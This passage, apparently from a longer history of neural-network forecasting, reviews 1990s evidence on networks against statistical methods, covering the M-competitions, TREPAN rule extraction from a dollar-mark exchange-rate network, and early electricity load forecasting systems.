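Patil concluded that too complex a network can do worse on a simple series. This agrees with what happened when the airline networks grew from two hidden neurons to four, but his table does not really support the conclusion. In 15 of the 59 series, the networks with 6, 16 and 24 hidden neurons have the same error to two decimals, and only the 12-neuron network differs. Networks of such different sizes would be unlikely to have the same error if they had all learned something about the series.

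The most likely explanation is how he scaled the data. He converted each set of twelve monthly inputs so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, and he also applied a logistic function to the output. If the fitting went badly and the output stuck near 0 or 1, the forecast was close to the lowest or highest value of the last twelve months, whatever the size of the network. So the results in the table probably reflect failed fits as well as the effects of network size.

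The same scaling put a ceiling on every forecast. A logistic output stays below 1, so none of these networks could forecast a value above the highest of its twelve inputs. On the airline series that would be fatal. July 1960 had 622,000 passengers, and the busiest of the preceding twelve months had 559,000, so the network would fall at least 63,000 short with any weights at all. A Box-Jenkins model has no such limit. (Sharda and Patil's test of 75 series used a different training program, so the ceiling may not apply there.)

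Other choices favoured the networks. Patil chose 12 hidden neurons because they gave the lowest average error on the withheld months, and then reported those same errors as the test results. AUTOBOX selected its models using only the training data. Patil also ran AUTOBOX without intervention detection, which adjusts a Box-Jenkins model for one-off events and sudden shifts.

Researchers had to choose settings for the fitting itself. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and the momentum sets how much of the previous change carries over into the next one. Patil tried nine combinations of the two, and on one monthly series the error of the two-month-ahead forecast ranged from 17 percent to 159 percent. A researcher who tried only one combination could have published either number. Patil sensibly used low values of both settings from then on.

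One of Patil's more hopeful findings is also weaker than it first appears. On the same series, the one-month-ahead error fell from 31 percent to 9 percent when the network had twelve outputs instead of one, and Patil thought that networks might capture a season better when they had to forecast all of it. But with twelve outputs, he had to exclude every withheld month that had also been a training target. This left only the last seven of the 18 months, so the two errors were measured over different months as well as on different networks.

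Patil also acknowledged that designers cannot simply see what a network has stored, any more than someone can extract knowledge by dissecting a brain. For one monthly series, he instead checked which past months the network's forecasts moved with. The forecasts, like the data, were most closely related to the same month a year earlier. This shows that the network had learned the seasonal pattern, though the correlations on his chart do not exceed 0.2. Like the later plots of the airline networks, this check tests the network's behaviour and does not require reading its weights.

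### One competition, two verdicts

Two teams took the M-Competition data further and came to opposite conclusions about networks that forecast directly.

Foster, Collopy and Ungar (1992), in *Neural network forecasting of short, noisy time series*, used the 384 annual and quarterly series. Networks that forecast each series from its own past did worse than standard methods. The researchers then used the network to set the weights in a combination of standard forecasts. For example, if exponential smoothing forecasts sales of 420 and a trend line forecasts 440, a network that gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produces 0.7 × 420 + 0.3 × 440 = 426. These combinations were more accurate.

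The second design partly answers the black-box objection. A manager can see that the forecast of 426 is mostly exponential smoothing, and she can follow how each of the two combined forecasts was made, but she still can't see why the network set the weight at 0.7. As long as the weights are positive and add up to one, though, the forecast has to lie between 420 and 440, which limits how far the hidden part of the model can move it. Forecasters can also combine methods without a network, using rules that anyone can check. Stock and Watson's *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* considers several rules for economic series, including equal weights and weights in inverse proportion to each method's recent squared error.

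Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996), in *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, reported results much more favorable to networks. They compared networks with six statistical methods from the competition on the 111-series sample, using forecasts that experts in each method had made in 1982. They fitted the networks under the competition's ground rules. The networks did significantly better than the traditional methods across the monthly and quarterly series, and did especially well on discontinuous series (those with sudden jumps).

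There is good reason to expect that last result. A hidden neuron with large weights can act as a switch, as one did in the airline study, whereas a weighted sum of past values can only respond to a jump in proportion to its size.

The teams disagree less than they appear to. Foster and colleagues had no monthly series, and Hill and colleagues claimed no advantage on annual ones. Annual series are short. Only eight of the 13 in Patil's sample had enough years for a network that forecast six years ahead. Short series give a network few observations to learn from, and a simple method needs fewer than a network does. It is quite possible that this alone explains why networks lost on annual data and won on monthly data.

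The studies overlap only on quarterly series, and there their results do conflict. The full competition had 203 quarterly series, while the sample of 111 had about a tenth as many. The studies also used different standard methods and different networks. Since a network's error could depend so heavily on its settings, two careful teams might well get different results even from the same data.

Another difficulty for both teams is that the withheld values had been in print for years by the 1990s. Even a researcher who followed the competition's rules exactly could know from earlier attempts which kind of network tended to do well on these series, an advantage the experts of 1982 did not have.

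### Company earnings and a laser

Outside the M-Competition, the results depended heavily on the kind of series. Callen, Kwan, Yip and Yuan (1996), in *Neural network forecasting of quarterly accounting earnings*, tested networks on the earnings of 296 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The networks' errors were larger than those of two standard linear models and smaller than those of a third, even though the earnings were seasonal and showed signs of non-linearity, which seemed to favour networks. Evidence of a non-linear pattern therefore does not guarantee that a network will find it in a few dozen quarters of data.

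The Santa Fe competition of the early 1990s showed networks at their best. Gershenfeld and Weigend, who organised it, set out the results in *The Future of Time Series* (1993). One of its series recorded the fluctuating intensity of a laser. Entrants received 1,000 measurements and had to forecast the next 100. The fluctuations follow strongly non-linear physical laws and the data contained very little noise, so 1,000 measurements were enough for a flexible model to learn the pattern. A neural network produced the best forecasts, though many of the worst also came from networks.

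The competition also included exchange-rate data, which was plentiful but had hardly any pattern. The networks forecast the rates no better than a random walk, which predicts that tomorrow's rate will equal today's.

Most business series fall between the laser and the exchange rate in predictability. A product's monthly sales might provide 60 or 100 observations, with a seasonal pattern, a trend and a lot of noise. A linear model captures most of the seasonal pattern and trend with a few parameters. A network can improve on the linear model only if the remaining non-linear pattern is large enough to show through the noise.

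### Forty-eight studies, eleven sound ones

In *How effective are neural networks at forecasting and prediction?*, Adya and Collopy (1998) evaluated 48 studies of business forecasting and prediction from 1988 to 1994, including some on electricity demand. Collopy had also worked with Foster and Ungar on the 1992 study.

They checked whether each study had tested the network validly and implemented it well. A test was valid if it compared the network with well-accepted methods, scored it on data not used in the fitting, and included a reasonable number of forecasts. To establish that the network was well implemented, a study had to show that the fitting had converged, that the network worked on new data, and that its results were stable.

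Of the 48 studies, 27 met the criteria for validity, and 11 of those also had a well-implemented network. Only three of the 11, from ten years of research, tested whether networks forecast time series better than statistical methods do. The other eight dealt with different kinds of prediction.

The headline result was more favourable to networks. Adya and Collopy counted 22 studies as informative and wrote in their abstract that 18 of these supported networks, though their text and table give 19. How they arrived at 22 matters more than this small discrepancy. They added to the 11 sound studies another 11 that had a valid test, a badly implemented network and a favourable result, but left out the five valid tests in which a badly implemented network had not done well.

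Counting flawed studies only when they favour networks biases the tally, though their reasoning is understandable. If a poor network loses, nobody can tell whether the fault lies with networks in general or with that one, whereas a poor network that wins has won in spite of its faults. When all 27 valid tests are counted, the share in favour of networks falls from more than 80 percent to about 70 percent. Of the 11 sound studies, seven or eight were favourable, depending on whether the total number of favourable studies was 18 or 19. That is still a majority, but the numbers are small, and most of the studies were not about time series.

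Only three of the 27 used cross-validation, in which a modeller repeatedly sets aside part of the training data, fits the network to the rest, and checks it on the part set aside. This helps her decide how many hidden neurons to use, or when to stop fitting, without using the test data. A researcher who skips it and has no other check may choose a network by its test results or by its fit to the training data, which would have meant choosing the most overfitted airline network.

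### Why the favourable results pile up

Even 70 percent is hard to interpret, because published studies are not a fair sample of the comparisons people made. Favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, a tendency called publication bias. Suppose that networks and standard methods are equally good, and that 100 researchers each compare them on one series. About 50 will see the network win. If 40 of those 50 publish their results, but only 15 of the other 50 do, then 73 percent of the published studies will favour networks. This can happen without any dishonesty, since a researcher whose new method fails may conclude that he set it up wrongly and move on, and an editor may see little interest in another case where exponential smoothing was good enough.

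The bias also occurs within a single study, because a researcher usually tries several networks and one standard model. If each of five networks had an even chance of beating the standard model over a given test period, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. The true figure is lower because the networks make similar errors, but reporting only the best of the five still gives the network a large advantage.

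The standard method used for comparison may also be weak. A network with twelve lagged inputs will easily beat a linear regression that has no seasonal lag, but the advantage comes from the seasonal lag. In the airline study, a linear regression with the right lags forecast all of 1960 as well as any network. If Faraway and Chatfield had tried only a regression on the four most recent months, almost any sensible network would have looked like an advance.

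Competitions partly solve all of these problems. The organisers set the test and withhold the answers from entrants, each method is run by people who want it to win, and the results table includes the failures as well as the successes.

### The M3 competition

Makridakis and Michèle Hibon ran the third M competition on 3,003 series, three times as many as the first. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*, the organisers especially wanted neural network researchers to take part. *Automatic neural network modeling for univariate time series* (2000) describes the network that Balkin and Ord entered.

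Balkin and Ord tested what promoters had promised in 1993, a network that needed no expert. Nobody could restart each fit 50 times and examine the plots for thousands of series, so they wrote a procedure that chose the network's structure automatically for each series. They reported that it competed well with the other methods but might produce poor results under certain conditions.

However, the network did worse than some much simpler methods. In *The M3-competition*, Makridakis and Hibon (2000) compared the results with those of the two earlier rounds and drew similar conclusions, the best known being that complicated statistical methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. Stock and Watson similarly report that exponential smoothing was often successful in the original competition.

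The automatic network entered in M3 did respectably, but simpler methods that a planner could follow did better. One entry cannot represent every possible network, and a specialist working on one series at a time could probably have improved on it. But most companies that forecast thousands of products could not afford a specialist for each, so an automatic network was their realistic option, and M3 was the fairest test of one in that decade.

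### What a forecaster could believe in 2000

In 2000, a forecaster with a few years of monthly sales had no good reason to expect a network to beat exponential smoothing or a Box-Jenkins model. She also had no good reason to expect it to do much worse, provided she kept the network small and checked it on withheld data. The evidence for a gain was strongest for long, clearly non-linear series with little noise, such as the laser data. The study by Hill, O'Connor and Remus gave her reason to try a network on monthly series and on series with sudden jumps, but after the M3 result she could not safely assume that it would win.

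She also had no reliable way to tell beforehand whether a network would do well, as Zhang, Patuwo and Hu acknowledged in their 1998 survey, *Forecasting with artificial neural networks*. Short memory, non-linearity and seasonality had each looked like a sign that it would, and the company earnings had two of the three. Her only safe course was to test the network against a good simple method on her own series, over several periods, and to choose the network's size without looking at the test results.

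The argument that accuracy should excuse opacity assumes that the opaque model is more accurate. On ordinary sales and economic series, it often wasn't, which weakens the argument, at least for the everyday forecasting of that decade. A manager who insisted on a model she could understand usually gave up little or no accuracy. The choice is harder when a network does forecast better. By 2000, a forecaster might reasonably expect to face that choice in a few areas, most of them with long records and strong non-linear patterns.

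## The dollar-mark exchange-rate network and the extraction of rules

In the 1990s some computer scientists tried to give forecasters both accuracy and readability. They proposed keeping the network and building a second, readable model that imitates it, which they called rule extraction. They tried this on networks including one that forecast the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. Andreas Weigend, who had helped to organise the Santa Fe competition, and his colleagues had built that network and wanted to understand what it had learned.

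Weigend suggested the task to Mark Craven, a doctoral student of Jude Shavlik's at Wisconsin, who had written an extraction program called TREPAN. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) reports the result in enough detail to show how well the readable model approximated the network.

### Reading neurons or questioning the network

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published a survey of extraction methods in 1995. According to Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, one distinction they drew was between methods that analyse individual neurons and methods that analyse only what the whole network does.

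Craven gives an example of extracting rules from a single neuron. The neuron has five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. It adds the weights of the inputs that are yes to a constant of −9, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. If the first two inputs are yes and the fifth is no, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever the other inputs are. This is one rule, and two similar rules cover the remaining cases in which the neuron outputs yes. For a larger network, the analyst derives rules for each neuron and combines them.

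This works if the neurons behave like switches. In the airline networks, most neurons' values changed gradually with their inputs, and a yes-or-no rule discards that information. Craven adds that a network may spread one idea over several neurons, in which case the rules for any single neuron may mean nothing to an expert.

The other approach is to feed inputs to the network, record its outputs and look for rules that produce the same outputs. This approach doesn't use the weights, which is an advantage when seven sets of weights can produce nearly the same airline forecasts. But there can be too many possible rules to check one by one. A rule can require each yes-or-no input to be yes, require it to be no, or ignore it, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

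Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four tests for extracted rules:

- Accuracy is how often the rules are right about new cases.
- Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network.
- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow them.
- Consistency is whether retraining the network and extracting again leads to rules that treat new cases in the same way.

Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. A perfect copy of a bad network has perfect fidelity and poor accuracy.

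### How TREPAN builds a tree

TREPAN queries the network without examining its weights. It produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a final classification. Craven and Shavlik described the program in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, and Craven's thesis describes a slightly later version.

TREPAN first runs every training example through the network and records the network's forecast. It then uses these forecasts as labels in place of the actual outcomes. If the network forecast a rise on a day when the exchange rate fell, TREPAN labels that day as a rise, because it is designed to copy the network, including its mistakes.

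TREPAN next generates artificial cases and labels them with the network. It can make as many as it needs, whereas an ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data because each question divides the cases and leaves fewer for the questions below. TREPAN draws each input's value from a distribution fitted to the training data and ensures that the case satisfies the conditions leading to the current point in the tree. In the 1996 paper, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

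The questions can take the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?" TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries adding other conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. The thesis version rejects an addition unless it significantly changes how the question divides the cases.

To decide where to ask the next question, TREPAN gives each unfinished branch a score:

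score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those cases that the tree classifies as the network does. If 40 percent of cases reach a branch and the tree classifies 10 percent of them differently from the network, the branch scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that only 5 percent of cases reach scores 0.025 even if the tree and the network disagree on half of them, so TREPAN works on the larger branch first.

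A branch ends when there is enough evidence that the network gives the same answer to nearly all the cases that reach it. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 unanimous answers are enough for 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the branch's cases get that answer. The whole tree stops growing when it reaches a size limit that the user chooses. The thesis version also measures the tree's fidelity on held-back data after adding each question, and returns the tree that scored best.

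### A small invented example

Suppose a café owner has a network that forecasts whether sales will rise tomorrow. Its three yes-or-no inputs are whether the weather service forecasts sun, whether the market next door will be open, and whether sales rose today. Each is true on half of all days, independently of the others. Unknown to the owner, the network forecasts a rise when sun is forecast and at least one of the other two inputs is true.

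She has records for 200 days. TREPAN labels each day with the network's forecast, then generates and labels 800 more cases. About 500 of the 1,000 cases are sunny, and the network forecasts a rise in about 375 of those and in none of the rest. The best first question is therefore whether it will be sunny. At this stage the tree forecasts a rise on every sunny day and on no others, so it agrees with the network in 875 of the 1,000 cases, a fidelity of 87.5 percent.

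The sunny branch scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and the other branch scores zero, so TREPAN splits the sunny one next. It keeps the roughly 100 sunny days from the owner's records and generates about 900 more to bring the sample back to 1,000. The best single condition is that the market is open, and adding today's sales while keeping m at one improves the test. The second question becomes "does at least one of these hold: the market is open, sales rose today?" The tree now matches the network in every case.

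If the owner had allowed only one question, she would have read that the network forecasts a rise whenever there is sun, which is wrong on a quarter of sunny days. Even with both questions, she cannot learn from a fidelity of 100 percent whether the café's sales actually rise when the network forecasts a rise.

### The dollar-mark network

Weigend's data ran from January 1985 to January 1994. He and his colleagues used the last 216 days for testing, 535 earlier days for validation and the remaining 1,607 for training. Of the network's 69 inputs, 12 came from the exchange rate's own past, and the other 57 described things such as interest rates, stock indices, currency futures and other exchange rates.

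The network had 15 hidden neurons, three outputs and 1,098 weights. One output forecast the next day's percentage change, scaled by how much the rate had recently been moving. The other two forecast when the rate would next change direction and how far it would move before then.

Because exchange-rate data are so noisy, the researchers used a training method they called "clearning", a blend of cleaning and learning. For each training example it tries to reduce

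½η(y − yᵈ)² + ½κ(x − xᵈ)²

The first term is the usual squared error between the network's output y and the true value yᵈ. The second allows the program to change an input from its recorded value xᵈ to a more plausible value x, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. η and κ determine the relative weight of the two terms. The researchers also removed weights during training, which left only 20 of the 69 inputs connected to the network.

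TREPAN sorts cases into classes and cannot describe a numerical forecast, so before extracting a tree, Craven reduced the task to whether the first output pointed up or down. Many forecasters need more detail than this. The airline manager, for example, has to justify a particular number, and a tree that explains only "more than last month" would not help. Craven proposed trees with numerical outputs as future work.

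### A tree with five questions

He ran TREPAN six times with different settings and kept the tree with the highest fidelity on the validation days. The tree has only five questions. The first is whether at least five of ten conditions hold, half of which compare an exchange rate with the futures price for the same currency. The others concern the dollar-mark rate, mark futures, German interest rates, and the returns on American and French shares.

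The remaining questions use three measures: the dollar-mark rate against mark futures (M), the dollar-Swiss franc rate against franc futures (F), and a function of mark futures alone (D).

| At least five of the ten conditions hold? | Further conditions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | M is −0.32 or higher | Up |
| Yes | M is below −0.32 and F is below −0.21 | Up |
| Yes | M is below −0.32 and F is −0.21 or higher | Down |
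| No | F is 0.06 or higher | Down |
| No | F is below 0.06 and D is below 0.37 | Down |
| No | F is below 0.06 and D is 0.37 or higher | Up |

Anyone can follow this tree by hand, which is a great improvement on 1,098 weights, but it is less clear how much a currency trader would understand from it. There are 252 ways to choose five conditions from ten, and two days with the same forecast may have no satisfied condition in common. One condition requires F to be below 0.39 and another requires it to be below 0.16, so a value below 0.16 counts twice. Craven's description of the program rules out such pairs, but his printed tree contains one. The tree also doesn't explain why crossing −0.21 on a Swiss franc measure should reverse a forecast for the mark.

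Craven measured comprehensibility by counting the questions and conditions in a tree, and he acknowledged that it is difficult to measure. A count is a reasonable way to compare two trees made of the same inputs, but it does not show that a trader could use either.

### Results on 216 days

Craven compared the tree with trees grown directly from the historical data by two other programs, C4.5 and ID2-of-3+. C4.5 is a popular program that tests a single condition at each question. ID2-of-3+ is his improved version of a program that uses m-of-n questions, as TREPAN does. He ran each program once with all 69 inputs and once with only the 20 that remained in the network. The simplest method in the table forecasts that the rate will move in the same direction as it did the day before. The numbers of correct days are calculated from his percentages.

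| Method | Correct days out of 216 | Accuracy (%) | Questions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 133 | 61.6 | | |
| TREPAN tree | 131 | 60.6 | 5 | 14 |
| ID2-of-3+, 69 inputs | 128 | 59.3 | 78 | 303 |
| ID2-of-3+, 20 inputs | 124 | 57.4 | 103 | 358 |
| C4.5, 20 inputs | 118 | 54.6 | 53 | 53 |
| C4.5, 69 inputs | 114 | 52.8 | 103 | 103 |
| Same direction as the day before | 114 | 52.8 | | |

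The network did better than one might expect after the Santa Fe competition, in which networks forecast exchange rates no better than a random walk. Someone guessing by coin toss would be right on about 108 of the 216 days and would reach 133 less than once in a thousand attempts. But the result covers only one test period for one currency pair, and coin tossing is a weak benchmark if the rate mostly moved in one direction. None of the differences between the methods in the table was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

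*Understanding Time-Series Networks*, the 1997 article in which Craven and Shavlik published the case, describes the extracted tree as equal to the network in accuracy. That is fair, since the gap was two days in 216. But the best of the directly grown trees was only three days behind the extracted tree, so it would be just as fair to call those two equal.

### Days when the tree and the network disagree

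The tree's fidelity was only about 80 percent. It reached that level after the first question and hardly rose with further questions, which Craven called disappointing.

Similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. Two unrelated methods with the same accuracies as the network and the tree would agree on about 52 percent of days. The network and the tree agreed far more often than that, so the tree did capture a good part of the network's behaviour, but they still gave opposite forecasts on about 44 days.

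When one method forecasts a rise and the other a fall, exactly one of them is right, unless the rate stays the same. In the published figures, the network was right on two more days overall than the tree, so it must have been right on 23 of the 44 days when they disagreed, and the tree on 21. They agreed on the other 172 days, and were both right on 110 of them, or 64 percent. The network therefore had some skill when the tree could explain its forecasts, but otherwise did little better than a coin toss.

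Craven's explanation, which fits this, was that most of the network's forecasts were close to zero, where a tiny change in the inputs turns a small rise into a small fall. A tree with a few questions cannot reproduce every such change of sign, but it can identify the days on which the network forecasts a large move. As evidence, he simulated trading on the forecasts, with a small charge for each change of position. The tree's profits closely tracked the network's, and both ended about ten percentage points ahead of the best directly grown tree. This evidence is indirect, since two methods can earn similar profits for different reasons. A table of fidelity by size of forecast would have tested the explanation more directly.

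A trader who follows the network and consults the tree for reasons has no explanation for the network's forecast when the two disagree. If the network forecasts a rise and the tree forecasts a fall, the tree's reasons, however clear, explain only the tree's forecast. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later included this problem in a general argument for using interpretable models instead of black boxes.

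Even when the tree and the network give the same forecast, they may reach it in different ways, and fidelity measures only whether the forecasts match. If the Swiss franc and the mark usually move together against the dollar, a tree can use the franc to imitate a network that depends on the mark. The forecasts will match until the two currencies stop moving together.

TREPAN's artificial cases add to this difficulty because the program draws each input separately and can combine values that never occur together, such as a high reading on one measure of the mark and a low reading on a nearly identical one. Craven partly corrected for this by refitting the distributions further down the tree, where earlier questions have already narrowed the cases.

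The method also does little to reveal failures in unusual conditions. TREPAN concentrates on cases that are likely given the training data, and its score gives little weight to branches that few cases reach. That is sensible for a short summary, but the worst forecast imagined for the airline network came after a strike, and a summary of its behaviour in ordinary months would probably have left that out.

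### Whether to keep the network

If the tree is about as accurate as the network, the trader could use the tree instead. Its rules would then be the true reasons for every forecast, and she would have forecast two fewer days correctly out of 216. Craven and Shavlik replied that nobody would have found such a good tree without the network. They reported that trees grown directly from the data were less accurate and harder to understand than the one extracted from the network.

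The reply makes sense because the actual direction of the exchange rate on a given day is largely unpredictable. A program that learns from the historical record keeps adding questions to fit this noise, much of which the network has already smoothed away. The network's answers follow a fixed formula, and TREPAN could collect up to 10,000 of them before choosing each question, whereas the other programs had only 1,607 training days in total.

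Craven also tested whether any program would do well with the 20 inputs the network had kept after discarding 49. With only those inputs, C4.5 improved slightly, but ID2-of-3+ got slightly worse, and neither program produced a small tree. The choice of inputs therefore doesn't account for TREPAN's advantage.

TREPAN's tree was much smaller than the others, with five questions against 53 or more, but the difference in accuracy was only three correct days, which could easily be luck. The size comparison is also slightly uneven, because TREPAN grew its tree from the most useful question outwards and kept the size that did best on the validation days, while the other programs grew large trees and then pruned them. TREPAN's accuracy barely changed after its first question, so a direct program limited to one or two questions might have done nearly as well, but Craven did not report such a test.

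Craven and Shavlik had better evidence from outside forecasting. In their 1996 paper, they tested TREPAN on four datasets covering heart disease, votes in Congress and two problems in DNA analysis. The extracted trees were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data on all four, and significantly so on three. On heart disease, accuracy was 81.8 percent for TREPAN, 74.6 percent for the better of the direct programs and 84.5 percent for the network.

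In one of the DNA problems, the tree that was supposed to explain the network matched the correct answers in 87.6 percent of cases but the network's answers in only 85.7 percent.

These results come from problems that Craven chose because networks already beat ordinary trees on them. There is little point in extracting rules from a network that has no advantage. He added further problems in the thesis, and a direct program beat TREPAN significantly on one of them, the pronunciation of English words.

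On this evidence, the best use of the dollar-mark network was to train it, extract the tree and then trade on the tree. The network would be needed again only when enough new data had accumulated to justify a new tree. *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (Craven and Shavlik, 1997) also describes a way to avoid extraction, which is to train networks simple enough to read. But Craven's program for this could not handle continuous inputs, and 48 of the 69 exchange-rate inputs were continuous.

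### Automata and sensitivity analysis

A decision tree suits a network that treats each day separately. A recurrent network feeds some of its hidden values back in as inputs at the next step, so its forecast depends on the order of past events. Researchers extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. An automaton is a small set of states with rules for moving between them. For example, in an automaton that forecasts the same direction as the day before, a rise leads to a state that forecasts another rise, and a fall leads to a state that forecasts another fall.

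Craven describes an earlier algorithm by Lee Giles and colleagues that finds the states by dividing the range of each hidden neuron's values into equal intervals. Each combination of intervals is a possible state, so three neurons with two intervals each give 2³ = 8 possible states. The algorithm then records which state follows which for each input. If the resulting automaton does not reproduce the training data, the algorithm repeats the process with narrower intervals.

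In 1996 Craven thought that such methods had worked on simple artificial languages but had not yet proved useful on real problems. Giles, Lawrence and Tsoi (1997), in *Rule Inference for Financial Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied a new hybrid method to a real problem, forecasting foreign exchange rates, and reported excellent performance. An automaton can handle only a limited set of symbols, so an analyst first has to convert the rates into labels such as "up" and "down". This makes the result easier to read but discards the size of each movement, as Craven's up-or-down tree did.

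Sensitivity analysis is less ambitious and only ranks the inputs by how much changing each one changes the output. It extends the experiment of adding 10,000 passengers to one month of the airline data to many cases and to every input in turn. In the invented café, switching the sun on or off changes the network's answer on 75 percent of days, while switching either the market or today's sales changes it on 25 percent. The owner learns that sun matters most, but not that the market matters only on sunny days, which she could have seen in the two-question tree.

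In *Economic Forecasting* (1995), a lecture on networks that forecast American industrial production, Moody used a sensitivity ranking to choose inputs. One network began with 48 inputs and forecast the percentage change over the next twelve months. Moody's group removed the least important input, retrained the network and repeated the process. Their estimate of the error on new data favoured keeping 13. A list of those inputs would interest an economist but would not explain why the network forecast a recession in a particular year.

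Moody's networks also had a clearer advantage in accuracy than the dollar-mark network did. He reported errors for January 1980 to January 1990, scaled so that 1 equals the variance of the series in the training period. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the networks' error was 0.64, compared with 1.20 for a linear regression with several inputs and 1.12 for always forecasting the training average. The gap with the regression was much smaller at one month ahead, 0.81 against 0.87. He called his results preliminary, and they cover a single decade.

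Moody did not think economists had an interpretable alternative that worked. Their large econometric models, with hundreds or thousands of equations, gave some insight into the economy but were "notoriously bad at making quantitative predictions". Many economists had therefore turned to linear time-series models, which he also called black boxes because they include few assumptions about how the economy works. An economist who reads every weight in such a model may still not learn what causes a recession.

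## Electricity demand: networks adopted without readable reasons

During the 1990s, about three dozen North American utilities adopted the same neural network system to forecast the next day's electricity demand, though nobody could read the reasons for its forecasts from its weights. A utility could score each forecast the next night, whereas Moody had to wait a year to score each of his forecasts of industrial production.

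### What a wrong forecast costs

Power stations have to match demand, which engineers call load, at every moment. In a thesis at Iowa State University, Daugherty (1994) describes how a utility uses a short-term forecast to decide which generating units to start, how much power each should produce, and how much spare capacity to hold in reserve. A large steam unit can take many hours to start, so the utility makes some of these decisions the day before. If the forecast is too low, it has to buy power at short notice or run expensive fast-starting turbines. If the forecast is too high, it spends money keeping an unneeded unit hot.

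Contracts can make forecast errors more expensive. In India, according to *Application of Load Forecasting Techniques to Indian Power System* (2002), a good day-ahead forecast helps buyers avoid charges for power they draw outside the agreed schedule. In the United States, NRECA's *Load Forecasting and Load/Storage Dispatch Using Machine Learning in the OMF* (2019), a bulletin for rural electric cooperatives, warns that a very small error can cost tens of thousands of dollars. For example, if a cooperative pays $10 per kilowatt of demand in its highest hour of the month, discharging a 5,000-kilowatt battery in that hour saves up to $50,000. If the forecast puts the peak at 5 p.m. and it comes at 7 p.m., the battery is already empty and the saving is lost, or the battery is recharging and the bill goes up.

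The task suits a network better than airline passengers did. Five years of hourly readings come to about 43,800 observations, whereas the airline training set had 119 usable months. The effect of temperature is also clearly non-linear, because people use more electricity both when it is cold and when it is hot. A simple invented formula shows the shape:

load = 3,000 + 50 × (degrees below 15 °C) + 80 × (degrees above 22 °C)

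This gives 3,500 megawatts at 5 °C, 3,000 at 18 °C and 3,640 at 30 °C. A straight line fitted to those points would be far too high in the middle. The effect of temperature also changes with the hour, since a cold spell adds more load at 7 a.m., when people get up, than at 3 a.m. An analyst has to think of such thresholds and combinations before writing them into a regression, but a network can find them in the data.

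### Six days in Seattle

Park, El-Sharkawi and colleagues (1991), in *Electric Load Forecasting Using An Artificial Neural Network*, trained a neural network on hourly loads and temperatures from the Puget Sound Power and Light Company, which served the Seattle and Tacoma area. The data covered November 1988 to January 1989, excluding weekends and holidays. The network for forecasts one hour ahead had ten hidden neurons, and its inputs were the hour of the day, the last two loads, the last two temperatures and the predicted temperature. Its average error over 30 test days was 1.40 percent.

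The comparison that mattered to the utility was with its own forecasts, which it made 16 to 40 hours ahead:

| Hours ahead | Network's error (%) | Utility's error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| 21 | 2.65 | 6.44 |
| 24 | 2.06 | 4.22 |

For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the network's error was half the utility's, although the utility's method also used cloud cover and humidity. These figures come from a single test set of six days. The utility's forecasts ranged from 16 to 40 hours ahead, which suggests that it forecast once a day for the whole of the next day. If so, each of its average errors may rest on only six hourly values, which would explain why its error more than doubles between 18 and 21 hours and then falls again.

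The test was also easier than real forecasting. Park and colleagues set aside six days at a time and trained on other days from the same winter, apparently including later ones. They chose the network's size based on accuracy but did not say whether they measured accuracy on the test days. They also forecast each day's peak, using a separate network with three temperature inputs and five hidden neurons, or 26 weights by the usual count. The period contains only 65 weekdays, so they had little more than two observations per weight, about as few as for the most overfitted airline network. The peak network's average error was still only 2.04 percent.

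In a printed reply to a reader, they called the work preliminary and said that several issues, including cold snaps, needed to be resolved before anyone deployed such a system.

Further work at Puget had a more modest result. In *Short Term Electric Load Forecasting Using An Adaptively Trained Layered Perceptron*, El-Sharkawi, Oh and colleagues (1991) found a network as good as the best of several other models, mostly commercial programs. Connor, Atlas and Martin report that a recurrent network beat both ordinary networks and various linear models in a forecasting competition Puget sponsored. Utilities went on to adopt ordinary networks.

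Other engineers soon reported successes. At the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, a team removed some of the connections in a network to shorten its training. *Weather sensitive short-term load forecasting using nonfully connected artificial neural network* reports that the network had an average error of 1.12 percent on peak load and beat a traditional statistical model. The network could forecast every hour of a week and treated weekdays and weekends differently.

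In Taiwan, researchers who had built a readable forecaster later built an unreadable one. Ho and Hsu (1990) wrote an expert system, a program that follows rules taken from specialists, for the island's power system. With the operators' help, they defined eleven daily load shapes, each with its own method of calculation. Two years later, in *Short term load forecasting using a multilayer neural network*, Ho, Hsu and Yang (1992) trained a network for the same power system, using a new procedure that sped up training.

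Engineers knew well that rules had a practical drawback, because specialists can find it hard to put their knowledge into words. Park and colleagues repeat a comment to this effect about an earlier expert system. A utility that relied on an experienced operator's judgement was therefore already using forecasts whose reasons were partly unreadable.

### ANNSTLF

The most widely used system was ANNSTLF (Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster). Alireza Khotanzad and colleagues at Southern Methodist University developed it with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry. According to EPRI's 1995 final report, the system could forecast up to seven days ahead.

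*An adaptive modular artificial neural network hourly load forecaster* describes the version from that time. It had modules for weekly, daily and hourly patterns, each containing several networks. Each module produced a forecast, and the program combined the forecasts using weights that it adjusted as results came in. It also adjusted the networks according to the accuracy of the latest forecast.

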